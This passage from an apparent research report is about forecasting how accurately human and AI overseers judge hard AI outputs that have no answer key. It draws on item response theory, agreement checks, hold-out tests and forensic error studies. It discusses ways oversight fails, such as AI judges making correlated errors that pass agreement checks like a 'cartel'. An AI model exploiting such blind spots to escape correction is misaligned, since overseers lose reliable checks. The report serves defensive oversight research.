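Carlson (2017), in *Unidimensional Vertical Scaling in Multidimensional Space IRT EAP TCC*, defends using a single scale in this situation. If items plotted by the skills they require lie along a curve, position along that curve can serve as a single measure. Carlson demonstrates this with simulated tests for six school levels. In a passage that Liao and colleagues quote, Carlson adds that people's skills must also lie close to the curve.

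Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021) argue in *Using a Projection IRT Method for Vertical Scaling* that scores become distorted if the mix of skills changes along the scale. They propose picking one skill, or one fixed mix of skills, and expressing performance on every item in terms of it.

Carlson's condition is plausible for children, because schools teach letters before words and most pupils follow roughly the same path, but overseers have no common curriculum. A statistician may be weak at reading code, and a language model may know an obscure method yet miss a mislabelled column. With a correlation of 0.6, overseers with the same skill 1 differ in skill 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so they would not lie close to a curve. Estimating the curve also requires scored items along its whole length, and the laboratory has no scored items in the hard range.

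The fixed-skill approach is more useful for understanding the overseer problem. Success on the skill-2 items still rises with skill 1, but slowly. In the example, these items behave almost exactly like items with a discrimination of 0.54 instead of 1 and a difficulty of 1.7 instead of 1. An evaluator who knew the correlation could forecast from this flatter curve and would then predict lower success for the overseers with the highest scores.

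### Lessons from linking school grades

Test developers face the same problem when they put exams for successive grades on one scale. They call it construct shift when exams for different grades measure different things. Strachan and colleagues note that almost all students eventually master the low-level skills, so items that distinguish younger students may provide little information about older ones.

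Yen (1985), in *Increasing Item Complexity*, examined a puzzling result of fitting the three-parameter model to tests with a wide range of difficulty. As the tests got harder, average discrimination often rose, and both abilities and item difficulties became less spread out. Yen suspected that harder items were also more complex, and derived how a one-ability model would behave if they were. The derivation correctly predicted the reduced spread in simulated data.

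Shrinkage of this kind would affect a forecast that uses the discrimination estimated from easier items. Suppose that estimate is 1 but the true value among the hard items is 1.5. An overseer whose ability is one unit below an item's difficulty would have an 18% chance of a correct verdict, while the forecast would be 27%.

Li's *Exploring the Full-information Bifactor Model in Vertical Scaling with Construct Shift* proposed a bifactor model, which gives each student one general ability that counts in every grade and other abilities that are specific to particular grades. In simulations, the model recovered most values well but slightly underestimated discrimination. A one-ability model overestimated discrimination, and its estimates of students' abilities got worse as construct shift increased. Its estimates of grade averages also got much worse.

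Li's model was fitted to scored answers from every grade. If a laboratory treats its hard items as a new grade, it has no scored answers for that grade and can't estimate the overseer's specific ability on it. The evaluator can only set that ability to the average and allow for its spread. For skills with a correlation of 0.6, this gives the same best guess as before, 1.2, give or take 0.8.

The choice of linking items, which students in two grades both answer, can also change the result. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) used data from a mathematics test for grades 3 to 7. Estimated growth between grades was much larger with linking items from the upper grade than with items from the lower grade, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade items also seemed the most vulnerable to changes in what they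 measured.

The evaluator faces a similar choice when using known-answer items to convert difficulties estimated from AI models into difficulties for human reviewers. As a precaution, the evaluator can do the conversion twice, once with the easier half of the known-answer items and once with the harder half. If the two conversions give an unlabelled item difficulties of 2.5 and 4, the forecast should cover both values.

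### Giving the forecast more than one skill

To use several abilities in a forecast, the evaluator needs to know which ones each unlabelled item requires. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, had a language model tag mathematics questions with the abilities they require, from a list of 35 that experts had reviewed. The list includes areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and broader processes, such as solving problems in several steps. They then estimated all 35 abilities for 41 language models and predicted which new questions each model would answer correctly.

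The AUC, here the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted score than one it got wrong, was 0.80 to 0.89 on new questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 on questions from a different one. The one-ability model scored exactly 0.500, which the test guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues gave every new question the same default difficulty, so the one-ability model had to predict the same chance of success on all of them and could not rank them.

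The results therefore show that the tags are informative, but not that 35 abilities are better than one. The tags may work partly by revealing difficulty. If nearly all the language models are weak at a certain kind of reasoning, a question tagged with it is likely to be hard for nearly all of them. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has one ability and predicts difficulty from the same tags.

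Thirty-five abilities are also too many for a small calibration set. Zhang and colleagues found their estimates unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. A laboratory with 300 known-answer items, each testing a single ability, would average fewer than nine items per ability.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate how much of each ability a question demands. A language model applies written rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and volume of work. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The ratings depend only on the question, so they don't change with which AI systems are tested. A system's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher.

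In the paper's example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect it to fail because its second ability is two levels below the demand. This prediction follows the conjunctive form, in which a surplus of one skill can't make up for a lack of another.

For actual forecasts, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a Llama model fine-tuned on the question text and with a simpler method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. These are the average AUCs, with more weight on the more accurate language models:

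| Questions to predict | Rated demands | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on rated demands held up best on unfamiliar material, where their lead over the other methods grew. But they still became less accurate there, which is where an evaluator would most need them. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate system in the study, AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in the combinations of demands their questions covered and to a shortage of very hard questions. The best systems still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the data contained little evidence of where they would start to fail. The forecasting method, a random forest, can't fill that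 gap, because it treats any demand above the highest level in its training data as if it were at that level.

The probabilities predicted from the rated demands were also fairly accurate, with an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. This is encouraging for forecasts about large batches, although the error on any one benchmark could be much larger than the average.

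Demand ratings may be most useful for finding gaps in the calibration set. If the known-answer analyses demand at most level 2 in causal reasoning and the unlabelled ones demand level 4, the evaluator can see that the forecast relies on causal reasoning at a level the calibration set didn't test. But the rubrics cover only the demands that someone thought to include, and they miss any skill needed only to catch a hidden flaw.

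In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) use a model that learns the relevant skills from the text of the questions. It turns each question's wording into a list of numbers, maps these to a few hidden characteristics, and compares them with each language model's hidden abilities. They tested it on 11 groups of questions, such as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, by training it on one group and predicting results in the same group or another.

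Within a group, the method worked well, ranking language models on individual questions better than a comparable one-ability model did. Across groups, it sometimes still predicted which models would do better on a question, but its predictions of which questions would be hard for a given model fell close to chance. The reported figures are the 90th percentile of the AUCs, so the AUCs for at least nine out of ten language models were no higher. An evaluator in the same position might learn which overseer to prefer on new work, but not which items that overseer is likely to misjudge.

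All three studies predicted how well language models answer questions, so they offer only indirect evidence about overseers.

### What known-answer items can't show

If every known-answer item tests skill 1, the one-skill model will fit those items well and pass tests of unidimensionality. More items of the same kind will make the estimate of skill 1 more precise, but they won't show that the hard items test a different skill. Hold-out tests won't show this either if the hard items in them also test skill 1.

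To allow for a second skill, the evaluator needs to know its correlation with skill 1. The table shows how much depends on this correlation for the overseer at +2 and the item of difficulty 1.

| Correlation between the skills | Expected accuracy | One standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | none |
| 0.9 | 68% | 59% to 77% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 50% to 77% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 21% to 64% |
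| 0 | 30% | 12% to 50% |

Results on skill 1 contain no information about the correlation. A value borrowed from elsewhere, such as 0.62 from the children's reading test, would be little more than a guess. The table also assumes that the evaluator knows the item's difficulty on the scale of skill 2, which is just as hard to establish.

If the evaluator can identify skill 2, the best remedy is to create known-answer items that test it, even if they are easy. Suppose the overseer judges 50 skill-2 items of difficulty −1 and has an estimated skill-2 ability of about 1.2. The standard error for skill 2 falls from 0.8 to about 0.4, compared with about 0.27 if the items had matched the overseer's ability. A laboratory worried about causal arguments in long analyses could learn much from short analyses with causal flaws that experts agree on, but only if judging short and long causal arguments takes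 the same skill.

### A check based on agreement

The overseers' verdicts on the hard items can partially check, without an answer key, whether the overseers who did best on items with known answers are still the most accurate. Two overseers who make independent errors tend to agree because both verdicts depend on the correct answer. If the best overseers are still the most accurate on the hard items, they should therefore agree with one another more than the rest do.

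Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, give the exact relationship. We record each acceptance as +1 and each rejection as −1. Let π be the average of an overseer's accuracy on correct outputs and accuracy on flawed ones, and let g = 2π − 1. This above-chance accuracy g is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two overseers' errors are independent once we know whether the output is correct, the covariance of their verdicts is

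Cov = g₁g₂(1 − m²)

where m is the share of outputs that are correct minus the share that are flawed. The formula holds because an overseer's average verdict is higher on correct outputs than on flawed ones by exactly 2g. Differences between correct and flawed outputs therefore move both overseers' verdicts together, in proportion to g₁ and g₂. With equal numbers of correct and flawed outputs, m is 0 and the covariance is simply g₁g₂.

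We can apply this to the two-skill example by adding a floor of 0.5 for both correct and flawed outputs. An overseer's chance of a correct verdict is then 0.5 + 0.5σ(θ − b), so g is σ(θ − b). The earlier figures of 73% and 54% become values of g. The table shows the expected covariance on hard items of difficulty 1, with the resulting rate of agreement in brackets.

| Correlation between the skills | Two overseers at +2 on skill 1 | Two overseers at 0 on skill 1 |
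|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same skill) | 0.53 (77%) | 0.07 (54%) |
| 0.6 | 0.30 (65%) | 0.09 (54%) |
| 0 | 0.09 (55%) | 0.09 (55%) |

The top overseers agree far more than the average ones if the hard items test the same skill, but this difference disappears if the items test an unrelated skill.

To run the check, the evaluator ranks the overseers by their known-answer results, divides them into a top group and the rest, and calculates the average covariance between pairs of overseers within each group on the unlabelled items. The evaluator then compares the two averages with the fitted one-skill model's predictions. With 300 unlabelled items and five overseers in the top group, random variation in the verdicts would give the difference between the groups a standard error of about 0.03. The choice of overseers matters more, because at a correlation of 0.6 the top group's average would vary by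 about 0.09 from one set of five to another, depending on how good its members happen to be at skill 2.

Comparing the groups also helps distinguish a change of skill from an error in the estimated difficulty. If the hard items test the same skill but have a difficulty of 2 instead of 1, the covariance falls to 0.25 in the top group and 0.01 among average overseers. If the difficulty is 1 but the items test a skill that has a correlation of 0.6 with the original one, the covariances are 0.30 and 0.09. The top group's covariance is similar in both cases, but average overseers agree less than forecast if the items are harder and slightly more if the skill has changed. If neither group agrees more than chance, the evaluator can't tell which explanation is right, but can no longer defend a forecast of high accuracy.

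An evaluator can also use the covariances to estimate each overseer's accuracy separately. Suppose outputs are equally split between correct and flawed, and three overseers have covariances of 0.20 (A and B), 0.10 (A and C) and 0.08 (B and C). Then A's g squared is 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.08 = 0.25, so g is 0.5 and A is right about 75% of the time. Parisi and colleagues extend this idea to rank all the overseers in a panel. An evaluator could compare that ranking with the known-answer ranking to estimate the missing correlation between skills, but the estimate would be very uncertain with a small panel. With fifteen overseers and no other error, an estimated correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.85.

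Shared errors can make the check pass when it should fail. Parisi and colleagues analyse a "cartel", a group of judges who all follow the same target instead of the truth. The covariance within the cartel depends on how closely its members follow the target, regardless of whether the target is right. Models that share training data could behave like this without colluding. Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest AI judges made highly correlated errors, even across companies, so these judges are a particular concern. A top group of them could keep agreeing after they were no longer more accurate than the other judges. The evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing overseers only across model families, or by comparing people with models, and by using the known-answer items to measure how often each pair errs together.

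Agreement also looks the same whether two overseers are both usually right or both usually wrong. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if each is right 75% of the time, and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 if each is right 25% of the time. Well-informed reviewers who all fall for the same kind of persuasive flaw would therefore pass the check.

A pass is thus weak evidence for the one-skill forecast. A failure is stronger evidence against it, because shared errors among the best overseers would usually hide a failure. Shared errors among the weaker overseers could cause a false alarm, though, by raising their agreement to the top group's level. If the check fails and the known-answer items show no shared errors among the weaker overseers, the laboratory should stop using existing scores to choose overseers for hard items until it has known-answer items that test the new skill.

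## Testing the forecast before relying on it

Agreement among the best overseers is only indirect evidence that they are right. An evaluator can test a forecast more directly by hiding the answers to the hardest known-answer items from the method and checking how well it predicts the overseers' accuracy on them.

### The hold-out test

The evaluator treats the hidden items as if nobody knew their answers:

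1. Rank the known-answer items by predicted difficulty, set the hardest aside and hide their answers.
2. Fit the model to the verdicts on the remaining items.
3. Estimate the hidden items' difficulty and record a forecast of each overseer's accuracy, separately for correct and flawed outputs.
4. Reveal the answers, score the verdicts and compare them with the forecast.
5. Repeat with a wider gap in difficulty between the fitted items and the hidden ones.

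If the items run from difficulty −2 to 2, the evaluator might forecast accuracy at difficulty 2 from items up to difficulty 1, then from items up to 0, then from items up to −1. The evaluator should fit the same number of items each time, because forecasts also get worse with less data. The most relevant test is the one whose gap is closest in size to the gap between the calibration range and the unlabelled items. Success across a narrow gap is weak evidence of success across a wider one. For example, if a reviewer follows curve A from the earlier example but the evaluator uses curve B, the error grows from 3 points at the edge of the calibration range to 28 points two units beyond it.

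For a fair test, the evaluator must estimate the hidden items' difficulty by the method planned for the unlabelled items. Suppose the laboratory will have to predict difficulty from content, and the hidden items have a true difficulty of 2. With difficulties estimated from other overseers' scored verdicts, the overseer of ability 1 would be correctly forecast to reach 59% accuracy. If the content-based predictions averaged only 0.5, the forecast would be 84%. A test that used the scored verdicts would pass without detecting the error that matters most. Running both versions is still useful, because if only the content-based forecast fails, the difficulty estimates are probably at fault, not the curve.

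The evaluator also can't estimate item difficulties from the same errors they are trying to predict. In the one-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of an item's difficulty makes the expected number of correct verdicts equal the actual number. If ten overseers get 58% of the hidden verdicts right and the evaluator estimates the difficulties from those verdicts, the "forecast" will be 58% whether or not the method works.

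An evaluator who changes the model after seeing the answers needs fresh hidden items to test the new version.

### How large a miss has to be

Suppose ten overseers each judge 20 hidden items. The forecast is that they will be right 69% of the time, but they are right 58% of the time. If all 200 verdicts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.69 × 0.31/200) = 3.3 percentage points. The 11-point gap would be 3.4 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

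However, verdicts on the same item are usually right or wrong together, because some items are harder than predicted and nearly everyone misses some flaws. If two verdicts on the same item have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The 200 verdicts then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, the standard error is 5.5 points, and the gap is about 2.0 standard errors. The forecast is also uncertain. If its standard error is 4 points, the gap falls to 1.6 standard errors, and the evaluator can no longer be confident that the method failed.

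The evaluator can estimate the correlation from how much the number of correct verdicts varies between items. With ten verdicts per item, the standard deviation of that number would be about 1.5 if the verdicts were independent and about 2.4 if their correlation were 0.2.

Adding overseers helps less than adding items. At this correlation, verdicts on 20 items are equivalent to at most 100 independent verdicts, however many overseers judge each item. Doubling the items to 40 would make the ten overseers' verdicts equivalent to about 143 independent verdicts.

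A bad forecast can easily pass a small test. With 20 items and ten overseers, a forecast that is 10 points too high would stay within two standard errors more than half the time. A miss of 5 points would not reach two standard errors until the test had nearly 100 hidden items. An evaluator should therefore report how large an error the test could have detected, not just that the forecast passed.

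### Hard items that somebody could check

A hard item can have a known answer only if somebody solved it, checked it or built it with a known flaw. Such items may be easier to judge than others that look equally hard, and adding more of them to the test can't remove this limitation.

Suppose experts can establish the correct verdict on 40% of the hardest analyses. Reviewers are right on 70% of these but on only 45% of the rest, because the flaws that experts miss tend to fool reviewers too. A forecast of 70% accuracy would match the hold-out result exactly but be 25 points too high for the unlabelled analyses.

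*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best material for a test of this kind. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors. The researchers focused on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out flaws that don't change the conclusion. Some errors may also be unlabeled because the experts didn't notice them.

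Recchia and colleagues also point out that a judge can reject a flawed solution without finding its real flaw. A reviewer who rejects a flawed analysis because of a harmless rounding choice is scored as correct, but may accept a similar analysis that rounds differently. Asking overseers to name the flaw and scoring their reasons would show how much of their accuracy on the hidden items came from rejecting solutions for the wrong reason.

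Known-answer sets can also be unrealistically tidy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, make this argument about two ways of getting accurate judgements from AI models on tasks that people can't supervise. One trains a model on easy tasks with known answers and hopes the skill carries over to harder ones. The other uses no answers at all and looks for judgements that are consistent with one another. The researchers argue that common test datasets give overoptimistic results because they lack three difficulties of real work:

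- **Distracting features.** Something other than truth may stand out more to the model. When the task was to say whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning.
- **Imbalance.** Nearly all the available examples may be good ones. On sequences of computer commands, unsupervised methods were poor at telling malicious from safe ones even when half the training examples were malicious, and they often got worse when 1% or none were.
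- **Questions without a definite answer.** On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, many methods were at least as confident about the politics. One ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several predictors, or combining the two approaches, helped only sometimes. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models that answered without written reasoning, so newer models might do better, and the researchers acknowledge that some datasets are artificial. But their criticism of test data applies equally to a hold-out test of overseers. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, warns that where no true labels exist, people may not notice that a method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

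An evaluator can make the hidden set harder in the same ways, by adding flawed analyses that look more polished than the sound ones and questions with no definite answer, which test whether overseers decline to give a verdict. Matching the real share of flawed outputs requires a larger set. If only 1% of outputs are flawed, a test with 20 flawed outputs needs 2,000 outputs in all.

### New items and new tasks

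Hidden items can also resemble the fitted ones too closely. If both come from the same collection of data analyses, the test shows whether the method can forecast accuracy on similar analyses, but the laboratory may need a forecast for other kinds of work.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) compared how well item response models predict a language model's accuracy on new questions from tasks it has already been tested on and on questions from new tasks. They collected the results of 65 language models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and fitted item response models to the results of 55 of them. They then gave each of the other ten a small number of questions and predicted its accuracy on questions it hadn't yet answered.

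| Questions answered so far | Average error on the same task | Average error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5 points | just under 7 points |
| 128 | 3.4 points | just under 6 points |

The figures for the same task come from a simpler set-up with one task at a time, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, eight times as many questions cut the error by more than a third on familiar tasks and apparently by much less on new ones. More data of the same kind can't remove the error that comes from a change of task. Spreading a fixed number of questions over more tasks tended to improve predictions on new ones, and it increased the advantage of a model with several abilities over a model with one. This is a reason for a laboratory to collect known-answer items from many kinds of work, even if it gets fewer of each.

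Errors of 6 or 7 points would be excellent for a forecast of oversight, but the conditions here were much more favourable than a laboratory would have. Krumdick and colleagues chose the new tasks at random, so these weren't systematically harder than the others. More importantly, they estimated the new questions' difficulties from the other 55 models' graded answers, which required an answer key for every question. A laboratory doesn't have one for its unlabelled items. The errors are also averages, and some tasks were much harder to predict than others.

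No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on overseers by fitting a curve, estimating difficulties without an answer key, and checking the forecast against hidden answers on harder items. Choi and colleagues studied whether AI judges are consistent, but not how accurate they are on harder work. Cong and colleagues measured how graders' accuracy fell with difficulty, but estimated the difficulty from the same graders' errors. So there is no track record to show how large such a forecast's errors usually are.

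### What fingerprint examiners show

Forensic science has more experience than AI research in measuring how often expert judgements are wrong. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decides whether they came from the same finger. Nobody has an answer key for real cases, but researchers can collect prints from volunteers and pair them up, so they know whether two prints came from the same finger even if no examiner can tell. This avoids much of the selection problem, though the pairs still have to resemble those in real cases.

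The best-known example is the FBI study mentioned earlier, with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported a false positive rate of 0.1% (declaring a match between different fingers) and a false negative rate of 7.5% (ruling out a true match).

A reanalysis by Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science*, reproduces the full counts:

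| Examiner's response | Pairs from the same finger | Pairs from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 3,703 (32%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| No match | 611 (5%) | 3,947 (71%) |
| Inconclusive | 3,875 (33%) | 1,032 (19%) |
| Mark not good enough to compare | 3,389 (29%) | 558 (10%) |

Examiners gave no definite answer in more than half of all cases, so the false-negative rate depends heavily on which cases are included. It is 5% of all pairs from the same finger and 14% of those that received a definite answer. The published rate of 7.5% covers only comparisons in which the examiner considered the mark good enough for identification, and it includes inconclusive answers in the total. All three figures are correct, so a forecast can be tested only if it specifies which one it predicts.

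Item response models allowed for the difficulty of each examiner's pairs and also helped show how examiners reach their verdicts. Luby and colleagues modelled each response as a series of decisions: whether the mark is usable, whether it contains enough information, which way the evidence points, and whether it is strong enough for a conclusion. This separated examiners' skill from their willingness to reach a conclusion. Most examiners gave 20 to 40 inconclusive answers, but some gave about 60 and others about 5.

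The examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was. Those who found the comparisons harder were no less accurate. As a group, they overrated the difficulty of moderately hard comparisons and underrated that of extremely hard ones. A forecast that relied on overseers' own ratings of difficulty would therefore be too optimistic on the hardest items, which matter most. Measured features of the images may be a better guide, and *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (2014) used them to predict difficulty and error rates.

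Fingerprint examiners don't always repeat their own verdicts. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a retest of 72 examiners about seven months after their first test. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive. A laboratory that wants to forecast accuracy months ahead should retest some human reviewers to find out how much their verdicts vary.

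#### Who took part and what they skipped

A study's error rate depends on which pairs it uses as well as on the examiners. Proficiency tests use mostly easy comparisons, while error-rate studies tend to use difficult ones, and neither uses a random sample of real cases. False-positive rates range from 0 to 4.2% across the studies that Luby and colleagues list.

The examiners may be unrepresentative too. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found that every black-box study they knew of relied on volunteers. They checked 60 firearms experts from US court records against two of the entry requirements for a major study of bullet comparisons, and only 38% met both. A laboratory would have the same problem if it tested its most eager reviewers and then gave the work to everyone.

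When people skip items, the errors they would have made on them can go uncounted. In a study of palm prints, examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false positives but were 18% of the active participants. They also seemed more likely to leave over half of their comparisons blank, though the evidence for this was weak.

Khan and Carriquiry simulated how many errors could go uncounted in the bullet study because examiners skipped comparisons. The study had reported a false-positive rate of 0.7%. They assumed that about 18% of answers were missing and that examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong. In the simulation, the reported rate was also 0.7%, but the true rate was 3.6%. Data released later didn't fit this scenario, because every false positive came from an examiner who had answered everything. The simulation therefore shows that the true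 rate can be much higher than a low reported rate, but not that it was in the bullet study.

Many studies also count inconclusive answers as correct, which rewards examiners for declining hard comparisons. A hold-out test of overseers can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy as a range. If overseers skip 10% of the hidden items and are right on 70% of the rest, their accuracy on all the items would have been between 63%, if they had gotten every skipped item wrong, and 73%, if they had gotten every one right.

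Hendricks and Neumann criticise the narrow intervals around the original fingerprint results because verdicts by the same examiner, or on the same pair, aren't independent. One of these results is how often examiners wrongly ruled out a match when the mark was good enough for identification, as a percentage of all same-finger pairs. Treating verdicts as independent gives an interval of 3.6% to 4.3%. Hendricks and Neumann's method, which allows for dependence within examiners but not within pairs, gives 0% to 6%. The criticism is right, but differences between examiners can't explain all of the widening. The interval would be only about 6 points wide even if 4% of examiners ruled out every true match and the rest never did, and real examiners surely differ much less. Approximations in the method probably account for much of the extra width.

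### Partial answers on hard items

A laboratory can sometimes learn something about an unlabelled item without working out its full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses specialists who can only rule options out. For example, a cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease without knowing what it is.

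In their method, each option on a multiple-choice question belongs to a different specialist. The evaluator picks one specialist at random for each question and asks whether that option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the question has a known answer. If not, the evaluator knows one wrong option. When there are K options and the AI's answer is wrong, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that the ruled-out option is the AI's own. The AI's error rate is therefore

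error rate = (K − 1) × share of questions on which the specialist rules out the AI's answer

With four options, if specialists rule out the AI's answer on 10% of these questions, the AI is wrong on about 30%.

An evaluator can use the same idea to measure an overseer. Suppose the specialists rule out an option on each of 300 such questions, and on 30 of them that option is the AI's answer. The AI is then wrong on about 90 questions. A reviewer who hasn't seen the specialists' findings accepts 225 of the AI's answers, including 12 of the 30 ruled out. If the reviewer accepts the same share (40%) of all 90 wrong answers, 36 of the accepted answers are wrong and the other 189 are among the 210 right answers. The reviewer therefore rejects about 60% of the wrong answers and accepts about 90% of the right ones. The evaluator can estimate these rates even though nobody knows the correct answer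 to any of the questions.

These estimates are imprecise. The 40% comes from 30 answers and has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions to estimate the AI's accuracy as precisely as with full answers, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. This is about four times as many questions with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

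Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets with known answers, and used those answers to simulate the specialists' replies. On summaries of medical papers, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 69%, compared with 70% from full labels. But the simulated specialists never made mistakes, and the method needs questions with a fixed list of options, which a long data analysis doesn't have. A statistician may be able to say that one step in an analysis is definitely wrong, which creates a hard item with a known answer. This works only for flaws that a single specialist can see, and every specialist may miss mistakes that arise between two fields.

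The answers to other items become known later, for example when a replication contradicts an analysis, a predicted event fails to happen, or a program breaks in use. The laboratory can record the overseers' verdicts and its forecast now, and score both when the outcome is known. This is probably the closest it can come to testing the forecast on the items it cares about.

Outcomes are an imperfect answer key because a sound analysis can lead to a prediction that turns out wrong. If outcomes match the correct verdict 90% of the time, and the mismatches are unrelated to the overseer's errors, an overseer who is right 80% of the time will appear right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The evaluator should correct for this before comparing the result with the forecast.

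The laboratory may also act only on analyses that overseers accept, so it never finds out whether the rejected ones were sound. It could estimate how many were sound by following up a random sample of them, where that is safe. The first outcomes to arrive may also come from easier work than the later ones.

### What to report with a forecast

Readers need enough detail to see how far the forecast goes beyond the evidence. A report should state:

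- who the overseers are and how the laboratory chose them, including the exact model and prompt for an AI overseer;
- where the known-answer items came from, who established the answers, how many of those answers someone rechecked for errors, and what share of the outputs was flawed;
- the calibration range, the estimated difficulty of the unlabelled items, and how the evaluator arrived at that estimate;
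- separate forecasts for correct and flawed outputs, with intervals that include uncertainty about difficulty, and the forecasts from at least one other curve that fits about equally well;
- the result of every hold-out test, including failures, with the numbers of items and overseers and the correlation between verdicts on the same item;
- how often overseers skipped an item or declined to give a verdict, and how the evaluator counted those cases;
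- any skills or kinds of flaw that the unlabelled items may involve but the known-answer items did not test.

In the example with ten overseers, the evaluator would report that the method forecast 69% accuracy and the overseers scored 58%. The evaluator shouldn't then use the same curve to forecast a single figure for even harder work. If there is good evidence that accuracy doesn't rise with difficulty, the evaluator can instead report an upper limit of about 68%, which allows for chance and for correlated verdicts on the 20 hidden items.
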